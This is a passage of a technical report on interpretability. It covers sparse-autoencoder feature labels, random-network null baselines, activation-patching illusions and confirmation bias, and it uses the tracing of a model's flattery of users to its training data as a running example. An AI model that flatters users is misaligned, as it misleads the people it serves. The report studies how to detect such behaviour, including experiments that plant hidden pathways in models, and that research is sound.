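By these totals, about half the features have good labels, and most of the rest follow no clear pattern, so they can't have one. But each expert sorted only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier did the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had sorted with help from a language model. The experts' own choices had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contains many difficult features, so the classifier may have done better on others. The experts put 18 to 24 percent of the features they sorted by hand in the noisy category, compared with 43 to 46 percent in the final totals. The system did not pick the hand-sorted features at random, so neither figure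 is a dependable estimate.

A version that used only automated scores classified 58 percent of the noisy features as "well explained" and just 10 percent as noisy. The experts, with help from their classifiers, correctly identified 67 to 87 percent. But the automated version accepted features with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing would earn 0.5 on each measure, so a stricter cutoff might have caught more of the noisy features.

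Human review has weaknesses too. One expert read the summary of the labels before the texts and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who started with the texts did not have this problem.

### Removing or blaming data by label

Suppose the million texts in the earlier example are training data, and the feature picks out the texts that teach a model to flatter. A developer has a language model delete every text that fits the label. This removes 50,850 texts, but 49,950 of them don't activate the feature, and 100 texts that do activate it remain. If the retrained model flatters less, the cause could be the removal of unrelated texts. If it flatters just as much, the 100 remaining texts might be enough to teach the behavior. Using the label to count texts would also make the concept look about 50 times as common as it is, at 5 percent of the data instead of 0.1 percent.

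The developer could instead delete the texts on which the SAE shows the feature activating. A broad label then wouldn't affect which texts are deleted, but it could still lead to the wrong explanation. Deleting texts that activate the "references to coffee" feature would remove some about funerals, and the developer might attribute any change in behavior to coffee. If the feature has low sensitivity, many texts about the concept will stay in the data. If the concept is split across several features, the developer needs to find them all. Bhalla and colleagues' method of grouping features that activate on the same texts helps with this, as long as the parts of the concept tend to appear together.

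A simple precaution is to read a random sample of the texts that a label selects and check how many activate the feature. In the example, only about one text in a sample of 50 would activate it, which would expose the problem before anyone paid for a training run. Reading the texts with the strongest activations wouldn't expose it, because the label was written to fit those texts.

### Labels as hypotheses, and proposed repairs

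Many people who produce automated labels don't present them as findings. OpenAI called its GPT-2 labels "imperfect" when it released them. Ronge and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers suggested treating automated labels only as hypotheses about what features represent. This defense is reasonable when people use labels to search for ideas, since checking a wrong label may take only a few minutes.

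Testing catches only some labeling errors in concept explanations, because developers often choose features by their labels. Someone searching for "flattery" may find features mislabeled with that word, and testing can rule these out. But if the feature that matters is labeled "relationship advice", the search will miss it, and testing the other features won't reveal it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make labels more accurate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test that uses texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, so labels that are too broad are more likely to fail. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters its examples with a language model that gives low scores to vague, catch-all labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows several descriptions per feature, since a feature can have several meanings. A survey,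 *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), calls for benchmarks with agreed correct labels and for tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, where a label that fit the original data may fail.

For shared labels, McCann proposes discrimination scoring. The judge sees one text that activates only the feature in question and another that activates only a similar feature, then picks the one that better fits the label. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. Comparing each feature with eight others, four times each, would cost about 32 times as much as one detection score. McCann also suggests a cheaper correction, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, even if many of the features with that label represent the same concept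 in different layers. It would also miss the coffee features, because their labels differ by a few words.

A better label doesn't help when a feature follows no pattern. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test can identify such features before anyone tries to label them. In their small sample of 56 features from a model with 135 million parameters, people scored below 30 percent on about one in seven features, not much better than guessing. A developer could leave those features unlabeled so that a search for "flattery" wouldn't return them.

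## Why a high label score does not show that a feature matters

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "mentions of rivers", and a judge that sees only the label can predict almost perfectly where the feature is active. The label is then accurate, but its high score doesn't show whether the network has learned something about rivers that it uses to predict text. The word "river" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE could find this pattern, and the label could score just as high, even in a network that had learned nothing.

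A developer who explains a model's flattery by pointing to a well-labeled "sycophancy" feature usually means that the model learned this feature and uses it. The label score doesn't test either claim.

### Running a method where there is nothing to find

One way to test an explanation method is to run all of it on a null model, which is something that can't contain what the method is supposed to find. If the result is equally strong there, the result on the real network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

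In the best-known example, from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same problem, often in a form that such a correction can't fix. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which depends on the texts and settings that happened to go into it. Researchers should therefore report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. To do this, they choose a measure T of how well the explanation fits, apply the method to B random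 networks, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that score at least as high as the real one. If 4 out of 99 do, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because a word like "awful" remains recognizable after passing through random layers, so a probe can learn to detect it.

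The choice of null model affects the conclusion. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how a small Pythia model represented their names. The embeddings that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Because this null model kept the trained embeddings, the test showed only that the later layers had added some geographic information. Testing whether the model had learned any geography at all would require randomizing the embeddings too.

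The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It also calls beating a random network a weak test, because several incompatible explanations of the real network might all pass it.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of test on label scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge the labels.

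For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This is consistent with an earlier Anthropic study, in which label scores differed between trained and random one-layer networks.

Heap and colleagues also included a control that they expected to score poorly. They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and label scores fell to about chance. The random networks, in contrast, received the same embedding each time a token appeared, which suggests that much of what the labels describe was already in the text.

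A little algebra shows how a random layer can preserve this structure. Suppose each activation x is a sum of a few directions d, with weights z that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx=\sum_j z_j\,(W d_j)$$

The directions change, but the weights z stay the same. If z₁ is nonzero only for "river", an SAE trained on the output can still find a feature that is active only for "river". The nonlinear steps in real networks may even help the SAE. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network made it easier to reconstruct with few features, even when the input was noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mostly preserve structure or create it.

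The features differed in sophistication, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy of zero, while one that is equally active on "river", "stream", "creek" and "Danube" has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, because entropy was also high in the noise control.

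Heap and colleagues found that the average label score stays high even when nearly all the features respond to single words. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE can also produce convincing features without having learned much itself. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but fixed either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values, then trained the rest of the SAE as usual. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

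They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on label scores and two other common tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, for example positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Causal editing copies feature values from one subject to another. After copying values from Tokyo to Paris to change the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

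The random baselines scored close to the fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these are the best results of different baselines, and no single baseline achieved all three. The table shows one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variation reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
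| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it changes none of the facts it should and leaves all the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than that. Some of the other comparisons are uninformative because their scores are also close to 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version.

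The soft-frozen decoder can also move well away from its random starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction the SAE needs, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and nothing restricts its encoder. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the maximum cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31, but it lowered the causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. The scores therefore don't depend heavily on the exact limit, though even 0.31 is far above the 0.02 typical of random directions.

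A label describes when a feature is active, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for label scores. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. The 0.87 came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder had learned when to activate each feature. The experiment shows that label scores are poor evidence of whether the directions are right, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that random activity looks as meaningful as learned activity.

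Across all the models and baselines, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the baselines' overall performance, but the gaps are small given how much of each baseline SAE is random. With 73,728 features to choose from, sparse probing will probably find one that fits a given concept fairly well by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

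### Passing the test without reading the label

A third null model replaces the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests, which use marked tokens, from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features.

The number of marks in an excerpt indicates whether it activates the feature. In excerpts that do, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the excerpt's strongest activation. In the others, it marks as many tokens as the average number with any activation in the activating excerpts. More tokens are active than reach 30 percent, so the inactive excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

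A rule that only counts marks, without using the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the labels. The rule requires information about how many marks the inactive excerpts have, but a version without it still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

This doesn't mean the judges were counting marks. When Chen redesigned the excerpts so that the marks didn't reveal the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but a Llama judge's score changed by only 0.001. A Gemini judge did seem to respond to a different clue, whether the middle token was marked. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active excerpt when that token was unmarked, though such excerpts may be harder to judge.

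Chen also found no proof that these shortcuts change which features rank highest. That is weak reassurance, because in 200 trials the test never detected a shortcut that Chen had planted.

A more direct way to check whether the judge uses a label is to give it a different feature's label. On new excerpts, Chen had a commercial model called Jev use each label to predict how active the feature would be on every token. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activity when Jev had the right label and 0.013 when it had another feature's label, so Jev was clearly using the labels. Paulo and colleagues' random labels did about as well as guessing, which suggests that their judge used the labels too. Chen recommends reporting each label score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

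### Measures that separate trained from untrained

Some newer measures do give low scores when a model has no learned features to find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. When they repeated this with a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although label scores could still be high.

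They also tested whether the features mattered to the network. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the features, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Leaving out stable features worsened prediction much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. This test comes closer than a label score to showing that a network uses a feature.

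Stability has limits as a test. As a group, unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every SAE, though each SAE divides that region differently, so they aren't pure noise. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. One older design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a test for image models. They matched SAE features to concepts that people had annotated in photographs, such as a bird's spotted breast. Then they used an image generator to change only that concept and checked whether the matched features responded. Suppose the generator adds spots, and the features for "spotted" go from being active in 20 percent of the pictures to 70 percent, while those for "plain" fall from 80 percent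 to 50 percent. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

Trained SAEs scored well above zero on this test, while untrained ones scored close to zero. One older measure had rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger SAEs match more concepts by chance, so the researchers subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Both kinds of SAE read activations from a trained image model, so the test shows that the SAE has learned something, but not what the image model learned. An equivalent test for flattery would use pairs of answers that differ only in how much they flatter.

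Sparse probing may also be more informative than the frozen baselines suggest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones, as long as the concepts involved features the SAE could be expected to learn. Another common measure, spurious correlation removal, gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin couldn't check label scores this way because artificial features have no text for a label to describe.

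### Features that are useful without being learned

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network learned a feature. A feature from a random network that is active on every mention of Morocco can still separate texts about Morocco from other texts. Concept-level attribution often uses groups from outside the model under study, such as embedding clusters. If a group is coherent and its label fits, a developer can remove its texts and see what changes.

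The developer can't treat the feature as evidence about the model. Many training texts in a group may mention Morocco even if the group was found with a random network, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model learned a Morocco concept from these texts and that the concept drives this behavior.

### A random baseline for an attribution claim

None of these studies applied a null model to a complete concept explanation, but doing so would not be hard. Suppose a developer fits a probe for flattery, uses it to score every training text, and finds that the highest-scoring of 500 clusters has an average score of 2.1. A language model labels this cluster "sycophantic advice", and the label scores 0.92.

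The probe learned its direction from answers tagged as flattering or not flattering. To build the null model, the developer shuffles these tags, fits a new probe, scores all the texts again, and picks the best of the 500 clusters. A language model then labels this cluster, and a judge scores the label. The developer does this 99 times. If the best cluster scores 2.1 or more in 30 of the runs, the p-value is 31/100, and the original cluster doesn't stand out. The p-value needs no further correction for the search over 500 clusters, because each run includes the same search.

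The label scores would probably be about 0.9 in the random runs too. The clusters existed before the probe did, so even a meaningless probe will select a group of similar texts that is easy to label. A score of 0.92 would then measure how well the texts were clustered and wouldn't be evidence about flattery.

Other versions randomize a different part of the explanation:

| What the developer randomizes | What a similar result would mean |
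|---|---|
| The tags used to fit the probe | A meaningless direction singles out a cluster just as strongly |
| The network's weights | The ranking reflects structure already present in the texts |
| The labels, by swapping them between clusters | The judge doesn't need the right label to score well |

Each null model should be as realistic as possible. A completely random direction is too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction will usually produce weaker scores than a real probe, even one fitted to shuffled tags. When the developer randomizes the weights, the probe must also be refitted, because the old direction has no meaning in the new network.

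If the flattery probe beats all 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.01, and the developer has good evidence that the cluster is unusually rich in whatever the probe detects. The developer still needs a retraining test, with its own random baseline, to find out whether those texts made the model flatter its users.

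## What counts as an interpretability illusion

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks consistent under one method or dataset but does not describe what the model does. Comparison with a random baseline can expose explanations that would have looked just as good with nothing to find, but it can miss misleading ones that hold up only on the texts or with the method that produced them. Since 2021, researchers have used the term "interpretability illusion" for quite different problems, some of which matter more for concept explanations than others.

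### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. One collection came from Quora questions, two from Wikipedia and one from online novels. BERT turned each sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. To find out what a neuron stood for, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

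The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date, and in the novels they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have given the neuron a clear label.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Two annotators read each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-direction sets and 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. Random directions were thus as easy to label as neurons, much like the features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, but that average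 seems to rest on few neurons, since the published counts add up to only 25 neuron sets in total.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. Neighboring sentences also tend to be similar, so ten of them will usually have something in common. The annotators' readiness to see patterns contributed too.

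The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's texts lie.
- A local concept forms a cluster of similar texts but has no direction.

They used word counts to look for directions of the first two kinds. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7 percent of neuron–word pairs. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of pairs showed one, and 1.9 percent showed one in all four collections. Chance would almost never produce a steady trend in all four, so BERT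 does have some global directions. But only about 7 percent of the steady trends in the novels were also steady in the other three collections. The two Wikipedia collections had the most in common, as expected.

### Labels from one corpus, training data from another

The usual procedure for labeling SAE features is prone to this illusion. Paulo and colleagues wrote their labels from a sample of one web corpus, and they suspect that a larger SAE learns more features specific to its dataset. A developer who applies such labels to preference data assumes that each feature means the same thing in chat answers as on web pages. If someone had labeled neuron 221 "song meanings" based on Quora text and then used it to search Wikipedia, they would have found sentences with dates.

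A concept explanation connects training texts to the prompts on which the model shows the behavior, so it has to be true of both. Projection difference measures a direction's activity on the training texts, while Concept Influence measures it on test inputs. If the direction represents flattery in the test answers but the format of a letter in the training data, a high score from either method supports a false explanation.

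The remedy takes little work. The developer collects the most active examples from the training data and from the test answers, has a language model label each set separately, and compares the labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that testing a description on new texts can show that it fits only one corpus, but not whether the model uses the direction.

The 2021 result may overstate the problem for SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence as a single vector that combines many concepts, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens and often responds to something narrow. A feature that is active only on "Morocco" will probably get the same label from any corpus that mentions the country.

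### Effects through a dormant pathway

Many researchers would answer doubts about a label with an intervention. In activation patching, they run a model on prompt A, save some of its activations, and copy them into a run on prompt B. If B's answer changes to A's, the copied activations seem to carry whatever distinguishes the prompts. Researchers can also copy only the part that lies along one direction v (of length one). If a and b are the activations on the two prompts, the patched activation is

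$$b' = b + \big[v^{\top}(a-b)\big]\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that subspace activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation on one prompt with the same part from another, can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when the patched subspace combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

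Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (1, 0) on prompt A, which gets a flattering answer, and (−1, 0) on prompt B, which doesn't. Later layers don't use the first number, and they add twice the second to a flattery score. The rest of the network contributes 1 to the score on A and −1 on B. Since the second number is zero on both prompts, this layer contributes nothing to the score.

| Copied from A into B | B's activations afterward | B's flattery score |
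|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First number | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −3 |

Copying A's value along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) into B gives B exactly A's score, but only because the difference in the first number pushes the second to a value it takes on neither prompt. Copying A's whole layer into B leaves B's score unchanged. An analyst who saw only the diagonal result might wrongly conclude that this direction carries flattery.

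Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence names two people, names one of them again as the giver of an object, and stops just before the recipient. If the two are Mary and John and the giver is John, the model should answer Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activations along it from one sentence to another changes the answer as intended. They trained directions for the order of the two names in an MLP block and in the residual stream. An MLP block is a part of a layer that processes each token separately, and earlier work had found that this one contributed little to the task. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared.

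| Copied | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three give similar results, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a component that later steps can't use, and copying the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found directions with strong effects after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP block between two communicating parts of a network, and consider it implausible that all these blocks take part in the task.

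### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a good explanation can fail the test that removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later steps (the table's middle row).

A critique of Makelov and colleagues' paper uses a toy network from that paper. The network turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third activation carries the input. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Copying activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5. Copying along only the part that affects the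 output gives 1.8, so a direction that does carry the input looks like an illusion.

This calculation is flawed because the patching formula needs a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Makelov and colleagues rescale such directions. With rescaling, the output is 5, so the good direction passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it actually removes it.

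However, the objection still applies in a different form. The illusory direction in the same network, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also gives 5 once its readable part has been rescaled. Because the network has only one output, every readable part lies along the same line, so both good and bad directions pass the test. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs, but its result isn't conclusive on its own.

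Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. The MLP direction removed 46.7 percent of the preference for the right name but changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single block rarely decides an answer, but that three blocks with this effect would. Both positions are reasonable, since the first figure measures how much the preference shifted and the second measures how often the shift was enough to change the answer.

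A stronger criticism applies to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because it was tested on new names and sentence templates.

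Wu and colleagues reran the name task and got nearly the same accuracies as Makelov and colleagues, about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP block. Both groups conclude that the block carries little or no usable information about name order, that DAS can find faithful directions, and that directions like the disputed one are common in MLP blocks. They disagree about how to interpret such directions. Makelov and colleagues see them as a side effect of linear algebra, while Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure".

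### What later experiments added

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these views. It shows that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range, and argues that whether this does harm depends on the claim being made. The diagonal in the flattery example supports the claim that someone could get the model to flatter by changing this layer, but not the claim that the layer causes the model to flatter. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 reply, so the two camps may have moved closer.

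Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used the effect of copying a whole activation, the bottom row of the GPT-2 table, as a general reference. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. They proved that the effects of perpendicular directions approximately add up to this whole-activation effect. In the flattery example, the two diagonals change the score by 2 and −2, which add up to zero. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions have an opposite combined effect, and training that rewards a large effect will tend to find such directions. Copying the whole activation had no clear positive effect at 4,630 locations, and DAS found a direction with a clear positive effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. Training DAS to match the effect of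 the whole activation removed most of the effect beyond that reference.

A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole activation doesn't prove that the direction is illusory. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also has a larger effect, at 140.7 percent against 123.6 for the whole activation. The comparison shows how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but the interpretation of the rest remains open.

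This is fairly reassuring for concept-level attribution, which mostly takes its directions from probes and SAEs. Neither is trained to change the output as much as possible, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's reanalysis of a 29-task benchmark, only DAS consistently exceeded the whole activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) guards against the illusion in a similar way, by choosing directions for their independence from one another rather than their effect.

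Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how readily DAS finds them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except when the researchers kept every neuron within its normal range. On a grammar task with a stronger natural signal, DAS made little use of the planted pathways in GPT-2 but used them more in the larger models.

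The same study casts doubt on the safeguard of distrusting activations that lie far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patch if the activation is unusual and the effect is large. In Liu and Chen's experiments, some distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway, and others were inconsistent. Checking whether later neurons left their normal range worked much better.

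With that check, they found almost no hidden pathways in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on the grammar task looked suspicious when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions. These results can't rule out illusions elsewhere. The check caught 80 to 94 percent of planted cases in which neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent of cases in which only the combination of values was abnormal. Liu and Chen also intervened only in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected illusions to be less common than in MLP blocks.

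### Simplified models that fail on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied a form of the problem closer to clustering. They trained small models to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does by comparing vectors for the current and earlier positions. The researchers simplified these vectors either by replacing each with the nearest k-means center or by keeping only the directions with the most variation.

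The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, even with only four dimensions. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. It seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar arrangements.

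Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on other programming languages, especially when they had to repeat an earlier name. In one model, simplifying one attention head (a component that draws information from earlier tokens) left 75 percent of these predictions unchanged in Java but only 61 percent in a language it was not trained on. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, so the problem depends on the task.

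Because k-means gives the largest differences the most weight, it tends to miss features that vary little, even if they matter a lot to the model. Suppose a set of preference pairs contains responses to users' essays. Most of the essays are good, and the accepted answers praise them but criticize the few bad ones. The embeddings barely reflect essay quality, so k-means puts all the pairs in one cluster, which is labeled "praise for the user's writing". A model that learned to praise only good essays would match this label on similar prompts, but not on a set of bad essays.

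This is an analogy, because Friedman and colleagues clustered vectors inside a model, not training texts. But it suggests another limit on what we can conclude from the R² of 0.9 that Bhalla and colleagues reported on prompts from the same dataset as their concept clusters. A simplified description can be accurate on familiar prompts even when it leaves out something important.

### Telling an illusion from an error or a partial truth

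If every explanation that fails somewhere counts as an illusion, the word means little more than "wrong". Three checks, in order, separate the cases:

1. Repeat the original measurement on new examples of the same kind. If the result disappears, the explanation was a plain error, such as a chance finding.
2. Use a method that played no part in producing the explanation to check whether the model does what the explanation describes when nobody intervenes. If it doesn't, the explanation is an illusion.
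3. If it does, measure how much of the behavior this accounts for, including on unfamiliar data. If much remains unexplained, the explanation is true but partial.

For a claim about training data, the independent method in the second check is a retraining test. For example, the invention questions in Tülu 3's training data explain only part of its tendency to reject true facts.

The disputed MLP direction in GPT-2, which the model is said to use to track which name came first, is harder to classify. The claim passes the first check, since the effect appeared with new names and templates and Wu and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy. On the second check, copying the whole block had an effect of −8 percent, but the effect should have been positive if the block contributed even part of the information.

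But a block could contain two real signals that cancel out, like the two diagonals in the flattery example, and copying the whole block would then have no effect. Makelov and colleagues concede this possibility but consider it unlikely, partly because such directions appear even with random weights, where training can't have created a pair of opposing signals. On this evidence, the claim about how GPT-2 completes the sentences is an illusion, although changing the direction shifts the model's preference between the names.

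Running GPT-2 on a large, varied body of ordinary text could overturn that verdict. The patch pushes the readable part of the direction to values it doesn't normally reach on these sentences, but it might reach them on other text without the patch. If it does, and the block affects the model's predictions there, the pathway is part of the model's normal computation, and the mistake was to connect it with this task.

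## Confirmation bias in reading concept explanations

Readers' expectations can affect whether they decide that a concept explanation fits a model's behavior. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Psychologists usually use the term for unwitting bias, where people may believe they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a lawyer who knowingly argues one side of a case. People show the bias even when they have no personal stake in the answer.

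Confirmation bias differs from post hoc selection, which misleads even a reader with no expectations. The highest of 16,384 z-scores can be a fluke even if a program picks it out automatically. A developer who tests a single feature chosen in advance avoids post hoc selection but can still see flattery in texts that contain little of it. Fresh data protects against post hoc selection, but a reader who knows the hoped-for answer can misread fresh data too.

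Nickerson connects much of the bias to a neglected question, which is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose one of 50 clusters made a model flatter its users. A developer picks a cluster at random and thinks its label fits. The odds that it is the cause are then

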